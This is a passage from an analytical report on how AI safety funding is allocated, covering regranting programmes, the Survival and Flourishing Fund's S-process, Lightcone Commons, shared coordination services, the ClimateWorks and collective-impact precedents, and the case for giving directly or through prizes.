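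- **AI Frontiers, $250,000.** Hendrycks gave the money to a publishing platform run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. A donor who valued his work there could have donated to it directly, so the grant made no use of his ability to find other people's projects.
- **SaferAI, $100,000.** Adam Gleave supported a French policy group whose leaders had little experience for the speed at which it was growing.

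Two of the regrantors defended their choices. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only weeks old, and said his WMDP grant was a fairer example because it was similar and had had more time to show results. Gleave pointed out that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money and was one of very few policy groups in the EU to have gained any traction.

Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen added that none of the three was necessarily a bad grant, but complained that larger funders or direct donors could have made them. He noticed that each was a large grant to an established organisation by a single, extremely busy regrantor. He was reluctant to turn this pattern into a rule, since busy people are often busy because they are good, and established groups sometimes make the best use of extra money.

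### Where the 2025 budget went

Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of the programme, lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, about three quarters of them for roughly $10,000 or less. Many are grants that a large foundation would struggle to process, such as $600 to present a poster in Tokyo or $10,000 for three months of software work.

More than half of the money went to eight projects. Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven, received $135,000 from four. Together they received a quarter of the budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported both in its 2025 round, so they were already known to funders. Still, two regrantors wrote that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the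 usual funders, and a third thought Forethought was short of funds.

Regrantors also used the programme in very different ways. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 of the 146 grants, many of them for travel or small research projects. Ethan Perez and Alexandra Bates made two each, all to projects that other regrantors also backed. Because regrantors were free to follow a hunch, some grants had no obvious link to AI, including $5,000 for work on organ donation and $8,000 for videos about free speech in the UK.

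When Manifund launched the programme, a commenter suggested hiring one person full-time to gather information about projects and pass it on to the regrantors. Manifund was open to the idea but wondered what role that would leave for the regrantors. The hire might have helped the less active regrantors, but would also have given everyone the same source of leads.

Manifund's plans for 2026 raise the same concern about independence. Many of the names in *Who we'd like as regrantors*, its wish list for budgets of $50,000, are past regrantors, former grantees, or staff at AI companies and well-known safety groups. The category for people with unusual networks contains one person, a student who works at Constellation, and Manifund admits that it could use more. In the three-circles example, adding another judge from a familiar circle would not make a project more likely to be found, though that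 judge might assess it differently, which is a separate benefit.

### Who pays when everyone likes a project

When regrantors have separate budgets, nobody is responsible for funding a project that several of them like. Chen remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The regrantors all thought both organisations were obviously good, but each had a reason to let someone else pay. In Apollo's case, Manifund intervened by arranging for three regrantors to share a $310,000 grant, its largest at the time, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023).

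The S-process replaces that negotiation with a rule. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts it with the usual arrangement, in which a donor gives a foundation money and general directions, and the foundation decides the details. In the S-process, several evaluators each work out how they would spend any possible budget, then compete to persuade the donor to follow their advice.

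At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant they want to support, showing how much they value the next dollar at each level of funding. Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 for two applicants, Alpha and Beta. Alpha's first dollar scores 10, and the score falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. Beta's score starts at 6 and also falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $600,000. Alpha gets the first $200,000, because each of those dollars scores higher than Beta's first. The software then splits the remaining $100,000 so that the last dollar to each applicant scores the same, which gives Alpha about $33,000 more and Beta about $67,000.

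The software lets several evaluators allocate money in turns (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). If others have already given Alpha a lot, the next dollar to it scores lower, and the next evaluator's money goes elsewhere. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators to set how much money each one directs, and can see how different choices would change the grants before deciding.

In 2025 the twelve evaluators worked in a main group of six and two groups of three, one focused on fairness and the other on freedom. Before the round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the freedom group to direct $2 million to $4 million. It directed $14 million of the total $34.3 million, while the fairness group directed $1.8 million. Instead of fixing each group's budget in advance, Jaan Tallinn could shift money during the round towards the advice he found most convincing.

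The groups also favoured different projects. The freedom group allotted $1.56 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while the main group allotted it $46,000, even though MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was a main-group evaluator. The main group allotted $1.42 million to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the freedom group allotted it $77,000. The disagreement was somewhat smaller than these amounts imply, because an evaluator may give little to a project that others have already funded well. Still, MIRI would probably have received far less if the main group had decided alone.

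About $29 million of SFF's 2025 funding round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Most of the rest went to biosecurity and various other causes, including fertility and longevity research.

### How long evaluators have

An evaluator in the fund's 2026 round criticised the fund in a post called *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had said the work would take 30 hours, but the required tasks alone took much longer. In one task, evaluators had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. The evaluator said this could not be done. They did not think they had read any application in full, and said that colleagues often worked from AI summaries.

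Ethan, who runs the organisation behind the fund, replied that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they divided up the closer investigations. Even an evaluator who spent all 30 hours on those 50 would have had only 36 minutes for each proposal. The previous year's round had about 120 proposals. Ethan also warned that a shorter application form would attract more low-effort proposals, which would take attention away from the rest.

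Lack of time and training can distort the curves too. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after the post's author objected. An evaluator who may have been the same person thought the curves had made more sense in context but endorsed the whole post. Evaluators also change from round to round, so nobody is responsible for following an applicant over the years, whereas a foundation's staff can do this.

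Applicants wait five months for a decision, and the round runs once a year. The fund partly offsets this delay with speculation grants, which selected people can approve before the round ends. These people approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. By contrast, *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund for its speed and describes it as one rich person empowering one capable person. Letting individuals decide alone makes a fund fast, whether it has one judge or fifty.

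Despite these complaints, the evaluator guessed that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. The post praises the basic idea because competing evaluators give different viewpoints a chance and the donor never hands control to a single body. One commenter could not remember a foundation's grantmaker ever publicly explaining why their own foundation was doing a poor job. Evaluators who serve for one round have less to lose by criticising the fund publicly.

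### What Lightcone Commons changes

Oliver Habryka helped build the software for the fund's rounds before opening Lightcone Commons in July 2026. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had already tried a faster version with about five evaluators and Tallinn as the main donor, which it described in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*.

The new platform keeps the competition between evaluators but lets them ignore applications outside their expertise. According to *Lightcone Commons*, each evaluator submits the order in which they would hand out money if they were the only funder. A donor who ranks evaluators might follow Alice's advice until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's first, then divide further money between them. If a donor joins or leaves, the software can recalculate every grant from the same orders.

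Habryka tells evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and 20 to 30 more each quarter. His staff first read every application and rate it from one to five stars. A commenter asked whether those ratings would affect where the money goes, which is a fair worry. Evaluators who skip most applications need some way to choose which to open, and if they all use the same ratings, the platform's staff will have a lot of influence over what gets funded.

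An evaluator who charges a 2% fee earns $20,000 for every $1 million donated on their advice. The fee pays for the work, but it depends on persuading donors, and it is the same whether the projects later succeed or fail. Donors have some protection because they can read evaluators' debates with each other before deciding whom to trust.

Nobody on this platform can veto anyone else's grant, so an unusual proposal needs only one willing donor, whereas on a committee a single doubtful member can block it. The lack of a veto would also let one optimistic donor fund a harmful project.

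Donors can give chosen people a budget for direct grants to projects that cannot wait for the next funding round. Suppose one of these people gives a project $10,000 now, and the next round allocates $40,000 to it. The first $10,000 goes back into that person's budget and the project gets the other $30,000. If the round allocates nothing, the budget stays $10,000 smaller unless donors refill it. This rewards people for funding projects early if the evaluators later like them. It also discourages them from funding projects the evaluators will never like, so donors who want unusual choices may have to top up those budgets.

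### What a donor gains by hiding interest

In the earlier example of splitting costs by budget, donor A has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while donor B has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. B could pay less by pretending to have no interest in the project.

| What B does | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| States its real interest | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
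| Claims no interest | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Claims no interest, then gives $50,000 after the round | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

If B claims no interest, B saves $83,333 and the project loses $50,000. B comes out ahead if a dollar spent elsewhere does more than 60% as much good as a dollar of that lost $50,000 would have done, since 50,000 ÷ 83,333 = 0.6. The last row is even better for B, because the project gets everything B wanted it to have and B saves $33,333, or $37,500 including the 5% fee.

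A pays that $33,333 instead, which leaves it less for the projects at the bottom of its list. If B cares about those projects as much as its own alternatives, hiding gains it nothing except the fee. The incentive to hide is strongest between donors who agree about one project and disagree about the rest. B can also lower its share without hiding anything, by bringing a smaller budget to the round. With $2.5 million instead of $5 million, it would pay $20,000 of the first $100,000 instead of $33,333.

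The platform makes this harder. Other donors can respond whenever someone changes their budget or order, and the round closes only when everyone has approved the result. A can lower its own offer if it suspects that B is holding back. A donor who follows an evaluator's whole list also has less chance to hold back on a single project. But the rules do not stop B from keeping quiet during the round and giving the $50,000 later. A donor who did this often would be easy to spot, and a bad reputation could hurt them in a field with so few large donors.

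A donor may also have an honest reason to leave a project to someone else. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that Good Ventures is often happy for other AI safety donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects it can't fund, and criticises evaluators for paying too little attention to this. Under a rule that splits every shared cost, flexible donors can end up spending money on projects that a less flexible donor would have paid for in full.

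### The first round

In July, Habryka's provisional list of donors for the first round totalled about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others contributed the same amount, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million, with more to follow if the round went well. Two people would supply around three fifths of the money. Two of the seven evaluators confirmed at launch, Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, had also been evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Manifund says its own wish list has little overlap with the platform's evaluators, so the two programmes together cover more networks than either does alone.

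Lightcone Commons was due to announce its first recommendations by 23 October 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to decide its 2026 grants in September. Neither list of grants appears to be public yet. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and to give most of the successful applicants at least some money within two weeks of applying.

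## The case for coordination and shared services

AI safety groups do much of their work separately, regardless of how donors choose which ones to fund. Each one rents an office, registers a charity, fills in forms and follows the same news, and nobody is responsible for jobs that would help all of them. Supporters of coordination think the field loses a lot as a result, and that one organisation serving every group could prevent much of that loss.

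In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks on its own. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), dozens of AI safety and governance organisations each followed the release, decided whether to react and wrote their own response. They duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradicted each other in public. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, then granted $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs standing coordination groups for about 130 organisations.

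The grant comes to $2,320 per organisation. If it covers the full cost and an hour of staff time is worth $50, Future Matters breaks even by saving each organisation about 46 hours. But no single organisation would save enough to cover the whole cost, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. An outside funder can solve this by paying for everyone. It is uncertain how many hours organisations lost over Mythos, because Founders Pledge was explaining its own grant and gives no estimate.

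### Shared offices and contacts

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a shared office in September 2023. According to a LISA job advertisement, the office houses organisations such as Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, several training programmes, and researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. Long-term residents pay varying rates, and Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.65 million in general support for LISA in March 2025 (Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025)).

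LISA published its theory of change early on, in an announcement that describes people who finish a training programme or a PhD and then struggle to find a job in AI safety because there are few openings. Many work alone, which makes them less productive. In a shared office they can get ten minutes of criticism on an idea, find collaborators and meet visiting researchers. LISA expects them to do better research as a result, start new organisations, and later take important jobs in companies, universities and government. It chose London partly because many capable people there can't or won't move to California.

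Suppose a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and a desk in a specialised office costs $6,000 a year more than a desk in an ordinary one. The extra $6,000 pays for itself if the specialised office makes the researcher 6% more productive. That seems achievable. LISA's early record includes influential papers and residents hired by leading groups, but it can't confirm a gain of that size because good researchers might have done as well elsewhere.

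One commenter on the announcement worried that the theory of change showed a route to impact without saying who would do what by when. They also worried that its last stages relied on a single channel, so one failure could block the whole route, and that each of its many stages could cause delays while AI advanced quickly. The commenter suggested a critical path plan, like NASA's for the Apollo programme, with more than one route to the goal.

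LISA's team did not reply to that comment, though the announcement does list risks. One was that residents would achieve little, so LISA planned to support many kinds of research and review residents' impact regularly. Another was that the best researchers would leave for AI companies, but LISA decided to count safety jobs there as a success. LISA has since written a strategy overview with a broader mission of supporting education and research.

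A shared office also supports its residents' work whether that work does good or harm. Lightcone Infrastructure closed a similar office in Berkeley in 2023, partly because its team doubted that growing the field was doing good.

### Shared administration

Before it can start work, a new project often needs a bank account, a payroll and a legal entity that can accept grants. A fiscal sponsor can provide these, so the founders begin sooner and spend more of their time on the project. If the project succeeds, it can set up its own organisation later.

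The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began as a sponsored project at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and later became an independent nonprofit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025)). LISA also planned to offer project sponsorship, formal employment and help with immigration.

Sponsorship makes the most sense for small projects. Suppose a host charges 8% of a project's annual budget, and the project would spend $40,000 a year to run its own administration. With a budget of $300,000, the project would pay the host $24,000 and save $16,000. The two options cost the same at $500,000, and above that the project would save money by leaving.

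Hosted projects can also create legal problems for their host, as some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants did. A cautious host may therefore make a project give up work that it could do if it were independent.

### Shared information and applications

Results from tests of AI models are hard to compare because testers record them in different formats. The same model can get different scores on the same test, and if nobody wrote down the conditions, a regulator can't tell why. The EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members, built a common data standard to fix this. CAISI, the US government body that tests advanced models, has adopted the standard, and Founders Pledge gave $63,000 for a public dashboard of results.

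For this to lower risk, testers have to use the standard, and officials have to compare the results and change a decision because of them. CAISI's adoption is good evidence for the first step. The dashboard is meant to help officials compare results, and whether the comparison changes their decisions depends on what they can do about a dangerous model.

Grant applications offer a simpler saving. Suppose 300 applicants each apply to ten funders, and a full application takes eight hours.

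| How they apply | Hours per applicant | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate applications | 80 | 24,000 |
| One application, adapted nine times at two hours each | 26 | 7,800 |
| One shared form | 8 | 2,400 |

If applicants reuse their text, as most would, the shared form saves 5,400 hours (compared with the middle row), worth $270,000 at $50 an hour. Compared with ten applications written separately, it saves 21,600 hours, or $1.08 million.

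A shared form may give funders more to read. If applicants who would each have approached three funders now apply to all ten, the funders read 3,000 applications between them instead of 900. At 20 minutes per application, that adds 700 hours of work for the people whose time Muehlhauser considers scarcest. Funders could share the first reading, as those on Lightcone Commons already can, but then one reader's mistake could hurt an applicant's chances with all ten.

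### Joint planning and response

Future Matters keeps its groups running between crises so that members already know each other when something happens. They can then share what they know, agree on who will do what, and respond before officials decide. For 130 organisations to all stay in touch directly, they would need to maintain 8,385 links (130 × 129 ÷ 2), whereas with a central coordinator they would need only 130.

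Other organisations handed two of the international groups to Future Matters because they saw the need for them but couldn't keep them going. This suggests that some members value the service and that coordination tends to lapse when it is nobody's main job. The handovers don't show whether members change their plans after a meeting, which is the step Weiss found difficult in public services.

Joint work is easier when everyone wants the same outcome. Groups that disagree about research methods can still agree that the UK's AI Security Institute should survive. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling, press work and shared messages to defend the UK's AI safety institutions.

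### Plans for Europe

Outside London, AI safety work in Europe is scattered across many countries and languages. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* proposes building a network from the bottom up. Volunteers would run local groups, which keep people involved by meeting in person and speaking the local language. National organisations would connect those groups with universities, companies and politicians. An international body would share resources and fund new groups in countries without a national organisation.

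The plan calls for an organisation like the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups, or the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. The institute's student groups each receive only $1,000 a year in basic funding, so a coordinator can start many of them cheaply. Starting locally is also an inexpensive way to test interest, because if nobody in a city is interested, a national organisation based there would probably struggle too.

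National organisations have started in different ways. Volunteers in Bulgaria began with nationwide online courses in 2024 and later built up meetings in Sofia. In France, students from four universities worked nationally from the start, and their association led to CeSIA, now a strong AI safety organisation.

Europe already has an international coordinator, the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). The author thinks it is still smaller than Europe needs, probably because it lacks money and the national organisations are too weak. But the author expects strong national organisations to coordinate by default, because their leaders will meet at conferences. If so, an international coordinator would be most useful in countries that have no national organisation, and less useful elsewhere as national organisations mature.

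### When groups want different things

A coordinator can solve some problems just by passing on information, without asking any group to give up something it wants. Suppose two groups each have time to brief one set of officials. Both value a first briefing in Washington at 10 and a first briefing in Brussels at 8, while a second briefing in the same place adds only 2. If neither knows the other's plans, both may go to Washington, for a total value of 12. If they talk first, one goes to Brussels and the total rises to 18.

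Now suppose one group wants officials to halt AI development and the other thinks a halt would do harm. Each may want to brief the same officials because the other is doing so. A coordinator can help them understand each other or find a smaller request that both support, but it can't fully satisfy both. The contradictory messages after Mythos could have come from either kind of problem, and Founders Pledge doesn't say which.

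ClimateWorks, an American foundation that funds and coordinates climate groups, ran into the second kind in 2021. It invited climate-justice groups to propose projects for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Many of them opposed the technology altogether, fearing that it would prolong the use of fossil fuels and that the machines would end up in poor neighbourhoods. ClimateWorks met the critics, but the two sides still disagreed even though each knew what the other thought. One critic, Basav Sen, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022) that "we kept going round in circles."

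### Whether the field needs a central plan

Some people want to go beyond sharing information and agree on a plan for the whole field. A post on BlueDot Impact's blog argues that AI safety needs better coordination, including a good plan. *The Missing Piece* describes technical researchers whose solutions have no route to adoption and policy specialists whose proposals lack technical grounding. Each group does sensible work by its own standards, but nobody checks whether the two groups' work fits together.

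The campaign group ControlAI makes a similar complaint in *Designing the DIP*. A plan to test models for dangerous behaviour may succeed completely and still leave a company free to ignore the results. ControlAI thinks such plans leave the hardest part to someone else, and if every group does this, nobody works on that part.

Suppose a safety method has a 60% chance of being discovered in time and, once discovered, a 10% chance of being adopted. The chance of both is 6%. Moving some people from research to adoption might change those figures to 50% and 30%, which would raise the chance of both to 15%. A central plan could show that too few people are working on adoption, even if each research group is doing well.

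But a plan can also direct too many people towards the wrong approach. Suppose the field could put all its resources into one approach with a 40% chance of success, or divide them among five approaches with a 15% chance each. If the five succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Dividing the work is better in this case because nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed.

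The answer changes if each approach needs a large team to make progress. If five separate attempts each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%, well below 40%. A central planner would need to know which case applies, and people in AI safety disagree about that too.

Supporters can reply that a plan may itself call for several approaches, and that publishing a flawed plan helps people find the flaws. This is a reasonable defence of a shared map of who is doing what, but a weaker defence of a plan that decides who gets money, because groups left out may lose their funding before anyone discovers they were right. LISA's office requires much less agreement, because its residents can share the space while working on opposing ideas.

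### ClimateWorks and its billion-dollar plan

In 2008 the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations tried a central plan for climate funding. They created ClimateWorks and pledged more than $1 billion over five years. Hewlett's $500 million was the largest grant in its history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*. The strategy followed a 2007 report with the goal of cutting emissions by 30 gigatons by 2030.

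*Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) describes how ClimateWorks used a plan that staff called the "Sudoku" to direct funding. With help from the consultancy McKinsey, which received nearly $45 million, ClimateWorks divided the world into six regions and five economic sectors. It estimated how much each combination could cut emissions and tried to steer its own money, and any new funders' money, accordingly.

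ClimateWorks achieved some emissions reductions but far fewer than its founders hoped. It backed two large campaigns, for an international agreement at Copenhagen in 2009 and for a US law limiting emissions, and both failed. A case study that Hewlett and Packard commissioned found that ClimateWorks had no clear structure, listened poorly to feedback and failed to attract other funders. Gayle Peterson, who wrote the study, called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". McKnight left after four years, upset that it had no board seat and little chance to contribute its expertise.

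Growing political opposition also contributed to the loss of both campaigns. The plan was based on the assumption that governments wanted to act and needed help with the details. Both campaigns might have failed under looser coordination too. Still, one unnamed person quoted in the case study said that the consultants' framework had kept ClimateWorks from working with social movements, an approach that might have mattered more as politicians lost interest.

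From 2012, ClimateWorks refocused on providing information and advice. It created a database of who funded what and hosted meetings where foundations compared strategies, though each foundation still made its own grants. Its income fell from $170 million in 2012 to $54 million in 2015, but its annual spending on staff was $10 million higher in 2019 than in 2012. It had also kept funding allied organisations because it thought it had to pay them to share information. Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president and a ClimateWorks board member, said this turned out to be untrue.

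Foundations gave $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion to climate work in 2019, about double the 2015 figure. Nobody has separated ClimateWorks' share of that growth from the effect of rising public concern. Critics say ClimateWorks kept a closed network, in which groups that disagreed with its strategy found it hard to get money. ClimateWorks has lasted, and has granted more than $2 billion since 2008 alongside 80 funders, according to its *About us* page. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2022 that donors did not often adopt its recommendations.

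### What studies of collective impact found

Collective impact, which John Kania and Mark Kramer described in 2011, is a method used in social programmes. Organisations from different sectors agree on a common agenda, measure progress in the same way, coordinate their activities and keep in regular contact, while a "backbone" organisation supports the whole effort.

Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues (2018), in *When Collective Impact Has an Impact*, studied 25 collective impact initiatives in the United States and Canada. They chose them from more than 200 submissions, and each was over three years old and clearly used at least two of the five elements. They interviewed people and read documents at all 25, then visited eight that used all five elements and had at least one documented improvement, such as fewer teenage births or a cleaner river.

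The executive summary by ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute, the two firms that ran the study, reports improvements at 20 of the 25 initiatives. The researchers used process tracing at the eight initiatives they visited. They wrote down how coordination might have led to the improvement, listed rival explanations, and checked each against interviews, documents and group discussions. They found no plausible rival explanation at three of the eight, and judged coordination necessary but not enough on its own at the other five. In Colorado, for example, an initiative against prescription drug abuse contributed to fewer overdose deaths, but new national clinical guidelines also influenced some of the changes behind the fall.

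The study is better evidence of how coordination can work than of how often it does. It had no comparison group, and the researchers picked the eight initiatives because they had succeeded. Most of the evidence came from insiders, and Spark had itself served as a backbone for several initiatives. The researchers were most confident about the first step, that coordination builds trust and commitment among partners, and less consistently confident about the last, that changes in services or policy improve lives. An AI safety coordinator could probably also document better relationships long before anyone could tell whether those relationships had reduced risk.

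Riehl, Henig and colleagues studied eight cities' education initiatives between 2015 and 2017, drawing on more than 290 interviews and observations. In *Building Impact* (2019), they concluded that these initiatives had a calming influence and "show promise", a more cautious finding than the 2018 study's claim that collective impact "undoubtedly" contributed to change.

Coordination was also slow. *Does Collective Impact Really Make an Impact?*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article by two of the 2018 study's researchers, reports that the eight initiatives took between 4 and 24 years to achieve their results. The five initiatives with no demonstrated improvement were 4 to 7 years old and had applied the method less fully, so they may have needed more time, better coordination or a different approach. A group formed to respond to new AI models has to be useful within days of a release,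 and neither study examined coordination at that speed.

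## The case for giving directly or paying for results

Sceptics think donors could do without many intermediaries. Some worry that support organisations will multiply while too few people do the work those organisations are meant to support. Others point out that individuals can make gifts that institutions avoid. Still others would rather pay for finished results than have grantmakers judge plans.

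### Organisations that support organisations

The best-known version of the first worry comes from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good. *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* (Wildeford 2015, published under his earlier name, Peter Hurford) describes a donor who pays someone to find mentors for new student groups. The mentors advise the groups, which recruit students, who graduate and give to effective charities. The plan could raise far more money than the donor has, and Wildeford had funded a form of it himself. But it is five steps away from helping anyone, and it can fail at any step.

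He worried more about what the recruits would do next. If recruiting looks like the best use of a person's time, the students may be told to recruit too, and so may the people they bring in. He compared this to an imaginary "Club Club", whose members only discuss how to find and keep more members.

Suppose ten people each bring in two more for every year they spend recruiting. If everyone recruits for three years, there will be 270 people and no research. If half the group recruits each year and the other half does research, there will be 80 people and 35 person-years of research. How much research gets done in the fourth year depends on whether the recruiters stop recruiting.

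| Plan for the first three years | Research by the end of year 4 if everyone then switches to research | If nobody changes plan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone recruits | 270 person-years | 0 |
| Half recruit, half do research | 115 person-years | 75 person-years |

Recruiting first is better on average if the chance of a switch is above about one in three. But the same reasoning supports another year of recruiting each time the group considers it, so the switch may never happen.

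AI safety has chains like this. BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient Giving funds, is developing a course on AI safety grantmaking. Its graduates would find founders, who would hire researchers, whose work a company might use. Kim (2026) wrote *What's wrong with grantmaking?* while working on that course. If grantmakers are as scarce as Coefficient believes, training them could be an excellent investment, but it helps only if all the later steps work.

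Wildeford wanted donors to be more sceptical of a plan the further it was from its final effect. He split his own donations equally between support organisations and direct work. He did not think the movement had fallen into the trap by 2015, and his argument gives no way to tell how much support work is too much. A commenter, Stefan Schubert, replied that economies grew richer as people moved from producing food to improving how others produced it. He thought people usually neglect indirect work because its effects are harder to see.

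The warning also applies less to grantmaking than to recruitment. *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (Shah, 2016) uses "meta" work to mean promoting effective altruism in general and hoping that good projects follow. A grant to a research group pays for a particular project, and the work can start within weeks. Grantmaking staff can also be cheap relative to the grants they make. If each of Coefficient's 75 AI safety staff cost $500,000 a year, they would cost $37.5 million in total, less than 4% of the $1 billion it expects to give in 2026. The trap is a bigger danger when the grants go mostly to training, recruitment and other support.

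Even some people who build support organisations discourage others from doing so. In a conversation with Chen, who was launching an incubator, Oliver Habryka said he had advised perhaps two dozen people against starting one, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the area. He was cautiously in favour of Chen's. Chen often meets undergraduates who have heard that a lot of money is coming and want to help distribute it, and he tells them to start projects that could use the money instead.

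### Gifts that institutions avoid

Some advocates of direct giving want more "unhobbled donors", people who will give quickly, publicly and without a tax deduction to projects that institutions find too risky. They think a dollar given in 2026 can do much more than one given in 2028, because new organisations need years to earn trust and some political decisions will be made before then. They also expect the largest new funders to begin by expanding existing groups, so the donors who pay for a group's first year may determine whether it exists when those funders arrive.

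Politics is their clearest example. American charities can do only limited lobbying. Social welfare organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s, can lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them. If a deduction is worth 35% of a gift, giving $100,000 to a charity costs the donor $65,000, so a political gift has to do about 54% more good per dollar to be the better choice. Open Philanthropy told one advocacy group that it set an especially high standard for such grants, citing their tax treatment and sensitivity.

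The number of donors also matters. An American can give a federal candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so a hundred people can give a campaign $700,000, a hundred times what a billionaire can give alone. The billionaire can spend more through independent groups, but those groups are not allowed to coordinate with the campaign.

Institutions also have limits that applicants cannot predict. Habryka told Chen that in its latest round the Survival and Flourishing Fund stopped making speculation grants to advocacy groups, after about 25 groups had been led to expect the money. He guessed that this held up between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was planning a rival platform when he said this, so he had a reason to stress the fund's faults. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of forum posts by Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that Good Ventures was reluctant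 to fund right-of-centre groups. When Good Ventures would not make a grant, Open Philanthropy referred it to other donors, but they turned down most of these referrals.

Individuals can also help groups that need to be independent of AI companies. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would struggle to convince anyone that it was independent if the OpenAI Foundation paid for its work. But much of the new private money has similar ties. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, about $37.8 billion on one estimate, and a group that judges Anthropic's models could not safely depend on that money either. The donors best placed to fund these groups may be people who made their money outside AI companies and do not yet give to AI safety.

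The intermediaries' best reply is that a good grant needs more than money. Manifund's *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* lists four other requirements: judgement, a supply of projects, someone to do the organising, and people's confidence in the programme. Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants for readers of his blog, is close to the independent donor that advocates have in mind, but he started out giving personally and ended up building a small intermediary. He supplies about a quarter of the money, and his readers supply most of the rest, along with the projects. Recruited judges help him choose, and Manifund has helped with payments.

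Acting alone does not always make funders bolder. In Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Alexander recalls that $60,000 could test some promising antibiotics or save twelve people from malaria. He worried that such comparisons would scare him into funding only the safest and most established projects.

Advocates of direct giving accept that most new donors will need advice, but they object to advisers who pool money from donors with different views and spend it according to an average of those views. An adviser could meet that objection by bringing each donor different projects. Regranting, which the same advocates recommend, would also meet it, but both approaches would still require intermediaries.

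### When every grant needs a decision

A grantmaker who has to judge each proposal can handle only a limited number. The Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The average grant fell slightly, from about $38,000 to $35,000, so giving out seven times as much money took nearly eight times as many grants. A funder can avoid this by making larger grants, as Coefficient did for Resolution, but only if there are organisations that can use them.

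Kim thinks the work is slow partly because funders judge the idea and the person together. An applicant has to work out what the field needs, design a project and be the right person to run it. Someone who has a good idea but doesn't want to run an organisation has nothing to apply for. When grantmakers have the idea themselves, they may persuade someone to apply and then find that the person isn't suitable.

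Her solution is to pay for ideas separately. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offers $1,000 for ideas it publishes and $10,000 for full proposals, then helps find money and a leader for each project. If funders published finished plans like these, they would only need to ask whether an applicant could carry one out. That should save time on each application, though somebody would still have to judge every applicant. With prizes and other payments for results, the funder doesn't even have to choose who does the work.

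### How a prize works

To run a prize, the funder announces a goal, a deadline, a sum of money and a way of judging success. Teams pay their own costs, and the funder pays only if someone succeeds. In 1996 the Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. By the time a team won in 2004, 26 teams had spent a total of more than $100 million.

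Prizes can also attract people grantmakers wouldn't have known to ask. In 2004, DARPA, a US military research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross 142 miles of desert. No car finished. DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course the next year. Leading members of the competing teams later founded Google's self-driving car project. Other prizes have ended without a winner, including Google's prize for landing a privately built craft on the Moon.

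Suppose a donor offers $10 million for a tool that can find 45 of 50 flaws that judges have secretly planted in AI models. Eight teams enter. Each spends $1.5 million and has an independent 15% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. The donor could instead cover all eight teams' costs with grants.

| | $10M prize | Grants to all eight teams |
|---|---|---|
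| Chance of a working tool | 73% | 73% |
| Donor's average cost | $7.3M | $12M |
| Teams' average combined loss | $4.7M | $0 |

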